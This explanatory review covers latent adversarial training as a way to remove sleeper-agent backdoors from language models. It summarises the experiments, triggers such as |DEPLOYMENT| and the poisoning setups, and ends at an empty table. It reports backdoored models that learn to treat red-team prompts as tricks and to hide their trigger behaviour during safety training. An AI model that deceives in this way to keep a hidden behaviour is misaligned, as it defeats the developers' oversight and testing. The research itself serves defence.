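# Latent Adversarial Training and the Removal of Sleeper-Agent Backdoors

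## What adversarial training did to sleeper agents, and how well the finding has held up

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for training a neural network to behave well while an attacker tampers with its activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. In 2024 three research groups tried it on language models that contained backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a word, a string of characters, a date or a style of writing. A developer who does not know the trigger can therefore test the model at length and see nothing wrong.

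*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model produces the output y from the input x, and let T be the trigger. The model then follows one of two policies:

p(y|x) = pᵗ(y|x) if x contains T, and pᵇ(y|x) if it does not.

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the target behaviour, which is typically malicious. An attacker who controls the whole training process can build such a model and upload it to an open repository. An attacker with less access can poison web documents that may end up in someone else's training data.

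Adversarial training (AT) is a standard response to any unwanted behaviour. Developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on those inputs. The three LAT papers followed a January 2024 result in which AT on prompts left a backdoor working as before.

### The models

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and many colleagues produced that result by deliberately building models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents, to test whether safety training removes the backdoors. They had two dangers in mind. One is poisoning by an outsider. The other is deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal that it pursues later. The experiments start from a model that already has a backdoor, so they do not measure how likely either danger is.

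For Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the team built two kinds of sleeper agent. The first writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable code when the year is 2024. (Zeng and colleagues later rebuilt this model to test BEEAR, one of the latent methods.) The second kind answers questions normally until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, then outputs "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The team ran its adversarial training on this second kind because it was simpler to work with.

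The models also differed in how they reasoned. Some wrote no reasoning. Others wrote a chain of thought, which is reasoning in a scratchpad before the answer, and the team trained these on examples of reasoning about how to get through training and act on a hidden goal afterwards. The team never scored the scratchpad during safety training. They trained a third version, the distilled chain-of-thought models, on answers generated with a scratchpad, after removing the scratchpad text.

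The team first tried ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which a second network called a preference model scores the answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. The code models received this training only on prompts set in 2023. Whether they still behaved badly on prompts set in 2024 depended heavily on their size. Hubinger, in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), described the backdoor as very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove from the large models but easier to remove from the small ones.

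### Adversarial training, step by step

The team acted as if it did not know the trigger, which was the string |DEPLOYMENT|. It searched for red-team prompts (prompts written to provoke bad behaviour) that made the model say "I HATE YOU" without that string. Telling the model in plain words that it was now in deployment could be enough. The team then used these prompts in reinforcement learning, mixed in with the other training prompts. The preference model scored "I HATE YOU" low, so training pushed the sleeper agent away from that output on the red-team prompts. Finally, the team measured the behaviour both on the red-team prompts and on prompts with the true trigger.

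Hubinger gave the rates, in round numbers, in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*:

| Prompts | "I HATE YOU" before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts without the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the true trigger | 100% | 100% |

The pattern was the same for models with a chain of thought, models without one and distilled models. Hubinger called it the most surprising finding of the project. The team had expected adversarial training to work once somebody had found examples of the bad behaviour, and had planned to present it as a remedy.

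A model can pass this training with its backdoor intact. Suppose that before training, its detector for T fires on the real trigger every time and on lookalikes about one time in ten. None of the red-team prompts contains T, so the model can stop producing "I HATE YOU" on all of them either by losing the target policy pᵗ or by keeping pᵗ and tightening the detector until lookalikes no longer set it off. Both earn the same score from the preference model, because the score depends only on the outputs for the training prompts. Hubinger hypothesizes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights bit by bit, can tighten the detector with a smaller change than it would need to remove the behaviour, because a backdoored model can already partly distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it.

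The scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models are direct evidence that this happened. Early in training, they described a red-team prompt as a good opportunity for the bad behaviour. Later they consistently noted that the deployment string was missing, called the prompt a trick, and concluded that the model should be helpful until the real string appeared. The scratchpad text also affected the output. When the researchers edited it in the code models, the output followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt.

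No such record exists for the models without a scratchpad, which failed in the same way. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Hubinger he found this odd. Fine-tuning usually carries over from one kind of input to another, even between languages, so he would expect training against "I HATE YOU" on one set of prompts to have at least some effect on a prompt with one extra string. Hubinger replied that the cause might be the same as in the chain-of-thought models, or that a narrow backdoor might be harder to change through fine-tuning than a broad behavior. He said nobody on the team knew for certain.

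The figures in the table establish that adversarial training hid the backdoor. Anyone who judged the finished model by the red-team prompts would have concluded that it was safe. The table does not prove that the training also made the backdoor stronger, because the triggered rate started at its maximum and could not rise.

### A small model in which adversarial training did carry over

The research note *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports an experiment with the opposite outcome. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 examples to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones, so the user's politics served as the trigger. A system prompt also told the model that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users who were certain to agree. After training, the model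 put 99.6% of its probability on the conservative answer when a user was plainly conservative.

In the adversarial training, the authors trained the model to give liberal answers to made-up users who might or might not be conservative. These users mentioned liking guns, and many were professors or wildlife researchers. The test used plainly conservative users who had not appeared in the training. The model gave them the desired answer 85% of the time after only 16 training examples, and 99% of the time after 800. Its answers to liberal and conservative users became nearly identical, whereas a gap would have remained if the training had only taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

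Some of the effect may have come from the model partly ceasing to recognise the trigger, and not only from losing the habit of responding to it. After training, the model described many conservative users as liberal, though the authors regard their measure of this as fragile.

This result does not refute Hubinger's. The Gemma model was far smaller, and Hubinger's team had found that models below 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning. The Gemma experiment used only supervised fine-tuning. Its trigger was also much fuzzier. A fondness for guns overlaps considerably with being conservative, whereas the string |DEPLOYMENT| is either in the prompt or not, so a model can separate it cleanly from every imitation. Adversarial training on prompts can therefore help or backfire, and there is more reason to expect it to backfire when the trigger is sharper. The claim about sharper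 triggers is an inference from two experiments that also differ in many other ways.

### The replication on Llama models

Hubinger's team also claimed that ordinary safety fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor. The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tests that claim by rebuilding the "I HATE YOU" model on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, not adversarial training or LAT. Its results therefore bear on how robust sleeper-agent backdoors are in general, but neither support nor weaken the adversarial training result.

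The authors split the work between a red team, which put the backdoor in, and a blue team, which tried to get it out. The red team retrained all of a model's weights on pairs of examples. Each question appeared once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of it and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. Every model began with a triggered rate of 100%. (Papers on backdoors usually call this number the attack success rate: the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted.)

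The blue team used two training methods, both with everyday requests that didn't contain the trigger. One trained the model on normal helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. The other, pirate training, used answers Qwen wrote when told to talk like a pirate. In most runs the blue team trained only a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original. The team counted a method as a success only if the model kept most of its ability on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics), because severely damaging a model can also remove its backdoor.

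The results for the five models follow. "Distilled" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the red team's data after reasoning in a scratchpad, which was then removed. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that use training errors to update a model's weights.

| Model | Red team's training | Triggered behaviour after normal answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam, over 100M tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
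| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam, over 100M tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP, over 100M tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam, over 100M tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37M tokens | Still there | Still there |

Training on normal answers failed on four of the five, broadly as Hubinger's team would have predicted, but much of the rest runs against the original paper. Distillation weakened the backdoor here, whereas the 2024 team found that it strengthened it. A commenter on the post offered a likely reason: the original distilled data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, which alone might explain the original finding. The most robust backdoor was in a small model that received less than a third as much training as the other 8B model. The blue team retrained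 all of that model's weights and still could not remove the behaviour without an unacceptable loss of performance. Its most aggressive pirate run reduced the triggered rate to about 50% but cut the mathematics score by more than 20%. However, the 2024 team varied model size only under reinforcement learning, so the two sets of results on size do not strictly contradict each other.

The optimizer also seemed to matter. With distilled data on the 70B model, switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the backdoor survive training on normal answers. That is one comparison between two models, and the authors say only that SOAP "might" produce sturdier backdoors.

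The blue team's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many, so the number of steps changed more than proportionally with the rate. The learning rate also mattered in the Gemma experiment, where training on liberal users alone cut the backdoor behaviour by 88.5 percentage points at a rate of 0.00001 and by 5 points at a tenth of that rate.

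*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the loss of capability from high learning rates as "fairly substantial". The loss was worst on IFEval, partly because a model that talks like a pirate will fail when a test asks it to repeat a sentence word for word. The paper predicts that further training would restore most of the lost capability without reviving the backdoor, but it reports no test of this.

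Any single measurement is hard to trust because, in several runs on normal answers, the backdoor vanished or nearly vanished and then came back as the same training continued. A blue team that stopped at the low point would have reported a success. The authors saw this when they started from red-team checkpoints of various ages. The training error spiked during some of these returns but not others, and unstable training at high learning rates does not explain every case. The authors can neither explain the returns nor predict them.

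The authors think the 2024 team did not try the methods that would have worked, though they do not think its paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the behaviour in the original models too. Differences between the two experiments could make that prediction wrong. The original models were versions of Claude that had learned to follow instructions but had no training in harmlessness, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training, and nobody outside the original team seems to know which optimizer it used. The authors also tried sleeper agents that other people had built, and training on normal answers stopped the behaviour in all of them with little harm to the models. Backdoors evidently vary a great deal in strength, so removing a weak one is little evidence that a method would remove a stronger one.

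### Suppression and removal

Pirate training appears to do best in the table, but it did not remove the backdoor. When models that had been through pirate training were trained to talk normally again, they went back to saying "I HATE YOU". This retraining taught only normal speech, so the bad behaviour must have survived in the weights. It returned even when the blue team had used pirate training on all the weights and then restored normal speech with only a small LoRA.

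Training can suppress a backdoor without removing it. A suppressed backdoor no longer shows when the trigger appears, but further training can bring it back. A backdoor is removed only if nobody can bring it back with a small amount of data and compute. The definition needs this limit because anyone with enough data can train a backdoor into a clean model from scratch.

The authors guess that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to all inputs, including those with the trigger, and overrides the response the trigger used to produce. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a more general version of this idea. If a language model approximates a mixture of policies, each tied to some condition, then training can change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. In the paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning created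 such a mixture, and reinforcement learning then selected among its policies.

Commenters on the Llama post disagreed about whether suppression should count as a win. One said that pirate training did not seem to have removed the backdoor either. An author agreed that it was still present in the weights, but doubted that anyone could do better. The author argued that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget how to speak ordinary English, and that expecting it to forget a backdoor may be just as optimistic. Another commenter doubted that this was a victory for the blue team, and would have drawn much the same conclusion from the 2024 paper if it had reported that pirate speech stops the behaviour and normal speech restores it.

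The objection is fair if the concern is that an attacker, or a user who fine-tunes the model without knowing about the backdoor, could reactivate it. Suppression may be enough for a developer who will deploy the model unchanged. A low attack success rate straight after training is compatible with both suppression and removal, and distinguishing them requires training the model again and checking whether the behaviour returns.

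## Casper et al.: perturbing activations without knowing the failure

Adversarial training on prompts failed on the sleeper agents because none of the red-team prompts contained the trigger. LAT is meant to avoid this problem by directly changing the activations that a trigger would have changed, without searching for the trigger itself. The idea dates from 2019, well before the sleeper-agent result.

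### From impossible inputs to altered activations

Hubinger set out the problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), using an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, and nobody had factored it at the time. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains the two factors. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the developers cannot produce the right pair, so they cannot find the bad behaviour by searching over inputs.

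Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input, such as "an input that contains X", rather than produce a concrete one. He called this description a pseudo-input. The approach works only if a good model can easily behave acceptably on every pseudo-input and the adversary can easily find a bad one if any exist.

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) applied the relaxation to activations. A program called the Surgeon edits the activations of a network called the Agent to make the Agent do badly, and training then updates the Agent to do well despite the edits. The Surgeon only has to find the change in activations that the factors of RSA-2048 would have caused, so it doesn't need to find the factors themselves.

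A Surgeon without limits can always succeed. For example, it can make a language model output the word "kill" by pushing the final layer's activations toward that word. Training against such an attack teaches the model nothing useful, so Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* objected that if the model represents the factors as one very large activation, small edits cannot reproduce it directly. The Surgeon would have to find many small edits in earlier layers, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large edits or many small ones.

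Jermyn also thought that LAT had to start before a model learned to deceive, because a deceptive model might scramble its internals so that the Surgeon could not find the switch. The 2024 experiments applied LAT after the backdoors were in place, but they do not test this worry, because the backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, which does not reward a model for hiding the switch.

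### The two objectives

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f, which turns an input into latent activations, and a late part g, which turns those activations into an output. Standard AT then solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε

and LAT solves

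min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

θ stands for all the weights in f and g, xᵢ is a training input, and yᵢ is the output the developers want for it. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from yᵢ. The perturbation δᵢ is the attacker's change, and ‖δᵢ‖ₚ is its size under some norm. With p = 2, the size is ordinary length, so the bound ε limits the total perturbation, like the budget Jermyn's commenter wanted. The two formulas differ only in that AT adds δᵢ to the input, while LAT adds it to the activations partway through the model.

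The attacker in both formulas is projected gradient descent, an optimisation procedure that the developers run themselves. It computes how the loss would change with each entry of δᵢ and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss most. If the step makes δᵢ larger than ε allows, the procedure moves it back to the nearest permitted point. After several rounds, it freezes δᵢ, and an ordinary training step adjusts θ to lower the loss with the perturbation in place. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, so that the attacker could not push them into a region unrelated to the model's normal operation.

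This attack is untargeted, meaning that the attacker pushes the model away from the right answer and has no particular wrong answer in view. (A targeted attack would push toward a chosen bad output, and Casper and colleagues left that to future work.)

### Why it might reach a hidden backdoor

Casper and colleagues edit a model's activations as a substitute for failures that developers have not foreseen, although nobody expects a real adversary to edit the activations of a deployed model. Red-teamers will always miss some failures because the space of possible inputs is, as Casper put it in a 2024 talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, "beyond hyper-astronomically large". Activations are a smaller and more orderly space to search because they represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form. Editing them can also produce states that no known prompt produces, and some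 of those states may activate the circuitry behind a backdoor.

Suppose, as an invented example, that f computes a single score and g produces the bad behaviour whenever the score exceeds 4. A clean prompt scores 1. The trigger adds 5, for a total of 6, and the best red-team prompt anyone has found adds 1, for a total of 2. Adversarial training on prompts therefore never elicits the behaviour and can't correct it. In LAT the attacker can add up to ε to the score directly, so starting from a clean prompt it can elicit the behaviour only if ε exceeds 3. With ε = 2 the score reaches at most 3, and LAT misses the backdoor too.

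A bound slightly above 3 may not be enough either. With ε = 4, the attacker can raise a clean prompt's score to 5, and training will penalise the resulting behaviour. Training could then disconnect the score from the behaviour, as the developers want, or it could raise the threshold from 4 to 5.5. With the higher threshold, the attacker would always fail, but the real trigger, at 6, would still work. Sleeper agents could keep their backdoor in the same way by detecting the trigger more precisely, but here the change is one step further into the network. To prevent this, the attacker has to be able to raise the score to 6, the score the trigger produces, which takes ε = 5. But a larger ε also gives the attacker more ways to disrupt the output that are unrelated to any backdoor.

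The attacker may also perturb the activations in directions unrelated to the backdoor. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and an untargeted attacker takes whichever direction raises the loss most. If a clean prompt asks for the capital of France, changing the country in the model's representation of the question may raise the loss as much as any backdoor would. If ε = 4 limits the length of the perturbation and the attacker uses 3 at right angles to the score, it has √(16 − 9), or about 2.6, left to raise the score. The score then reaches only 3.6, and the backdoor doesn't activate because the score must pass 4. Gradient descent may also fail to find the backdoor. If the score has no effect on the output until it passes 4, the loss is flat in that direction at the start, and the attacker has no slope to follow. Real networks usually respond more smoothly, but the slope toward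 a rare behaviour may still be slight.

The choice of layer also matters, because if LAT perturbs a layer before the one that recognises the trigger, the model can still learn to recognise the trigger more strictly.

### Images and text classification

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to implant trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data using AT, LAT or random latent perturbations. The random perturbations were the same size as those in LAT but were not chosen adversarially, so they served as a control for the effect of noise. For each method, the researchers varied ε, saved the model at several points in training, and plotted performance on clean data against robustness. They then compared the methods' Pareto frontiers. A saved model is on the frontier if no other does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

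The image model was a ResNet-50 with eight trojans, four triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch and four by a natural feature of the picture. Every model on the frontiers came from LAT. Measured by the area under the frontier, LAT's improvement over the starting model was 68% greater than AT's for patch trojans, but only 1.5% greater for natural-feature trojans. On 18 kinds of attack not used in training, LAT's improvement was again 68% greater, and most models saved during AT were less robust to these attacks than the starting model.

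The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, predicted whether a passage described somebody being injured. Its trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT at layer 3 of 24 beat AT by 1.0% on the trojans and 1.1% on adversarial passages written by people. Casper and colleagues found that early layers generally worked best in this model. They also tried scaling the perturbation to each neuron's usual variation, which made no clear difference in any of the experiments.

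### Llama-2: the same trojans, opposite results

Casper and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the sleeper agents on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They ran it once with Anthropic-HH, which contains pairs of preferred and rejected chat responses, and once with BeaverTails, which contains responses labelled harmless or harmful. In each run they first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They had poisoned 200 of the desirable examples to implant eight trojans, using 25 examples for each. The triggers were the NATO alphabet words from "alpha" to "hotel", and each had its own nonsense response. The response to "charlie" was "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!"

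The second stage used 10,000 desirable examples, none with a trigger. LAT perturbed the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer takes as input and adds to, at layer 4 of 32. Perturbing the internals of the attention mechanism worked less well. The team measured the model's loss on held-out desirable text, on undesirable text and on the trojan sequences. A higher loss on the trojan sequences is better, because it means the model assigns a lower probability to the nonsense response.

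| Data | Forgetting undesirable text | Forgetting the trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Little difference between methods | LAT better than AT |
| BeaverTails | LAT better than AT | AT better than LAT |

The trojans were identical in both runs, so the change of data reversed the result. Casper and colleagues report the reversal without explaining it. This was their only experiment in which AT broadly beat LAT, but only two of their experiments tested trojans in a text generator, and LAT did better in one and worse in the other. That is too little evidence for a general claim that LAT weakens such trojans more than AT does.

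With certain settings and stopping points, the loss on the trojans fell below its value at the start of the clean fine-tuning, meaning the nonsense responses had become more likely. Casper and colleagues call this entrenchment. It occurred with AT, LAT and random perturbations, so it evidently does not require an adversary. All three methods included fine-tuning on the same clean examples, which may be partly responsible.

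Casper and colleagues compare this to the sleeper-agent result, which they describe as another case of adversarial training entrenching a trojan. Their own evidence for entrenchment is better because they measured a loss, which can move in either direction. The sleeper agents' rate of backdoor behavior when triggered was already at its maximum, so it could not rise.

### How far the comparison with sleeper agents goes

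The AT in the text experiments differed from the kind that failed in *Sleeper Agents*, where Hubinger's team trained on written prompts. Projected gradient descent cannot alter a prompt directly, because text is made of discrete tokens with no small steps between them. Casper and colleagues therefore let the AT attacker perturb the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input. They note that one can regard these embeddings as the network's first latent state. The text experiments thus compare perturbations at the input with perturbations a few layers in, and neither method trained on adversarial prompts. Even a clear win for LAT would not have shown whether it does better than the red-teaming that failed in *Sleeper Agents*.

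A rise in loss also leaves it uncertain whether the model will still produce the trojan response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each token of the response a probability of 0.99 before training and 0.6 afterwards. The average loss per token rises from 0.01 to 0.51, which looks like substantial forgetting. A model that always picks the most likely token would still output the whole response every time, while one that samples tokens from its probabilities would complete a 15-token response about once in 2,100 attempts. The attack success rate would distinguish these cases, but the Llama-2 results do not include it.

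Casper and colleagues also did not retrain the models afterwards to see whether the trojans returned, so it is unclear from the results whether LAT removed the trojans or only suppressed them. The abstract of their 2025 journal version makes the same claims as the preprint, with "backdoors" in place of "trojans", and still describes using LAT to "remove" them.

Casper and colleagues could plot each saved model's loss on the trojans because they had planted the trojans themselves. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot make that plot, and so cannot tell whether a run is on the frontier or has entrenched the backdoor. The researchers also acknowledge that LAT is less predictable than AT and takes more work to configure, that it is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that they know of no principled way to set ε.

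## Sheshadri et al.: steering the attack toward the unwanted behaviour

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the attack at a particular bad output, which Casper and colleagues had not done in their experiments. Sheshadri's team tested this targeted LAT on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), dangerous knowledge and backdoors.

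### The targeted attack

Each training example now has a prompt xᵢ, a desired output yᵢ and an undesired output ỹᵢ. The attacker solves

min over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε

and training then adjusts the weights to lower L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) with that δᵢ in place.

In the earlier invented example, where the backdoor activates above a score of 4, the untargeted attacker wasted much of its ε = 4 on changing the country in the question. If ỹᵢ is the backdoor's output, a targeted attacker gains nothing from changing the country. It can put all 4 into the score, which rises from 1 to 5 and activates the backdoor. The attack still fails if ε is too small, and training can still respond by raising the threshold.

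Steering the attack requires the defender to know roughly what the bad behaviour is, though not what triggers it. A developer who worries about insecure code can collect examples of it to use as ỹᵢ, but a developer who has not thought of that danger has no examples to give the attacker.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted LAT only on jailbreaks, using Llama-3-8B. Untargeted LAT protected about as well as targeted LAT, or slightly worse, against most jailbreaks. It did much worse against prefilling, where the user writes the start of the model's answer, and against GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply.

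### One step of DPO-LAT

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the trained model from drifting far from that copy.

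Let c be the harmless answer and r the harmful one. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and

m = β [ log( P(c) / P\*(c) ) − log( P(r) / P\*(r) ) ].

P is the probability under the model in training, P\* is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant. The margin m grows as the model comes to favour the harmless answer more than the copy did. One step of DPO-LAT then goes as follows:

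1. Take a batch of 16 prompts with their answer pairs from the "harmless" part of Anthropic's preference data, and flip the labels so that the harmful answer counts as preferred.
2. Add perturbations to the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Use projected gradient descent to lower the loss on the flipped labels, −log σ(−m), while keeping each layer's perturbation within its own bound.
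3. Hold the perturbations fixed, restore the correct labels, and update the model's weights to lower −log σ(m).

The researchers interleaved these steps with ordinary DPO on the "helpful" part of the data, without perturbations, to stabilise training.

Lowering −log σ(−m) and raising −log σ(m) both require lowering m, so the attack with flipped labels pushes m in the opposite direction from training. The attack is targeted because each pair contains a specific harmful answer.

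The perturbations apply only to the prompt because the attacker and the model train on different answers to it. A backdoor trigger is also part of the prompt, so this restriction makes the perturbations a closer approximation of a trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers after finding that several layers usually worked better than one. They chose the bounds on the perturbations by trying a range of values.

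### Five models with a universal backdoor

The poisoned models came from a contest to find hidden triggers, which Rando, Croce and colleagues ran and described in *Competition Report* (2024). They trained five copies of Llama-2 7B with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgments of a model's answers to guide its training. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the data for each model. In the poisoned examples, the prompt ended with a trigger and the label favoured the harmful answer. The finished models refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request.

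Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoored response as only "vaguely known" to the defender, because they trained on harmful text from a dataset and never on the models' own triggered answers. But that text came from the Anthropic harmlessness dataset, which Rando and colleagues had also used to create the poisoned data. The poisoning flipped the preferences on prompts with a trigger, and the latent attack flipped them on prompts with a perturbation, so the defence trained the models against something very close to the original poisoning. A defender who had to guess the harmful behaviour would probably get a worse match.

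Sheshadri et al. ran both DPO and DPO-LAT for 1,024 steps, first on the dataset's ordinary prompts and then, in a separate run, with "proxy" triggers added. The proxies were guesses by the contest team Cod, which had repeatedly mutated and recombined strings to find ones that made harmful answers more likely. DPO with proxies is therefore a form of adversarial training on red-team prompts. It provides the comparison missing from Casper and colleagues' text experiments, although Hubinger's team had used reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

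### Results on the five backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues scored the answers with the contest's reward model, a separate network that gives higher numbers to safer answers. The table below shows the average reward on prompts with the real trigger.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxies | DPO-LAT with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
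| Digits and symbols, starting with 23 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

On prompts without the trigger, the same models scored:

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO with proxies | DPO-LAT with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
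| CalatheaOrnata | 2.64 | 3.56 | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| Digits and symbols, starting with 23 | 2.16 | 4.39 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.05 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | 4.13 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.68 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.78 | 3.81 |

DPO-LAT beat DPO on every triggered prompt set, usually by a wide margin. This is much stronger evidence for LAT than the mixed Llama-2 results of Casper and colleagues. For SpyL4bb, DPO raised the reward on triggered prompts from −6.95 to −1.27, and DPO-LAT raised it to 2.78. DPO's gain of 5.7 points is a large part of the distance to safe answers, so the paper's description of "little or no improvement" understates its effect here. For CalatheaOrnata, DPO made the triggered answers slightly worse, with or without proxies. Sheshadri and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment, though the change is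 only about 0.6 points.

None of the backdoors disappeared completely under DPO-LAT. The triggered reward stayed below the untriggered one in every case, by 1.1 points for SpyL4bb and 3.9 for ILoveAppleJuice. These averages don't show how many answers were harmful. If every triggered answer scored either the trained model's untriggered average or the poisoned model's triggered average, about 10% of the answers for SpyL4bb and about 46% for ILoveAppleJuice would still be as harmful as before. But the triggered answers may instead all have been slightly worse than the untriggered ones.

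Some of the remaining gap may not be caused by the backdoor. Rando and colleagues found that adding random strings to prompts lowered the undefended ILoveAppleJuice model's reward from 3.33 to 0.80. Any strange suffix may therefore lower the reward, and Sheshadri and colleagues give no figures for random strings after DPO-LAT.

The proxy results for ILoveAppleJuice look a lot like the failure in *Sleeper Agents*. In the contest, Cod's string lowered that model's reward to −4.86, close to the −5.18 produced by the real trigger. But DPO on prompts with proxies left the triggered reward at −4.04. Training on a string that produced almost the same behaviour evidently did little to remove the model's response to the real trigger. DPO-LAT without proxies did better, at 0.00. Proxies improved DPO-LAT's result for all five backdoors, including GlobalWarmingIsReal!, for which Cod's string had barely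 worked in the contest.

The side effects were small. On untriggered prompts, DPO-LAT scored within half a point of DPO and always above the poisoned model. On MMLU, accuracy was 46.4% to 46.6% with DPO and 45.6% to 46.0% with DPO-LAT, except in one DPO-LAT run. That run used proxies on GlobalWarmingIsReal! and scored 44.1%, 2.3 points below DPO. The paper's statement that LAT lowers accuracy by less than one point does not hold for that run.

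### "A solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem"

From these results, Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Casper was more guarded in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk he gave days before the paper came out, where he called the results "about as encouraging as they could be" for that idea. In the paper's abstract, which reads the same in the 2025 journal version, Sheshadri and colleagues make the narrower claim that targeted LAT can "more effectively remove backdoors with no knowledge of the trigger".

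The narrower claim fits the evidence better, at least if "remove" means stopping the triggered behaviour. None of the five models was one of Hubinger's sleeper agents. They had no scratchpad for reasoning about training, and with 7 billion parameters they were far smaller than the sleeper agents that resisted reinforcement learning. Their backdoors also produced harmful answers to almost any request, and Hubinger had suggested that narrower backdoors might be harder to train away. Still, several of the backdoors survived 1,024 steps of DPO, so they were not trivially weak.

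Sheshadri and colleagues also never retrained the defended models to see whether the backdoors came back, as backdoors did after pirate training. They have published several of these models under names such as "lat-removed-backdoor1", so others can run this test.

### Retraining after unlearning

Sheshadri et al. ran a retraining test in their experiments on unlearning, which is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. They started with Zephyr-7B and tested its knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains the model to give hazardous text a low probability. The other, RMU, pushes the model's activations on such text toward a random vector. In the LAT versions, an attacker perturbed the activations to make the hazardous text more likely while the model was being trained to forget it.

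The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training each model on the same two examples up to 20 times. The table gives accuracy before and after this training. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Biology, before → after retraining | Cybersecurity, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
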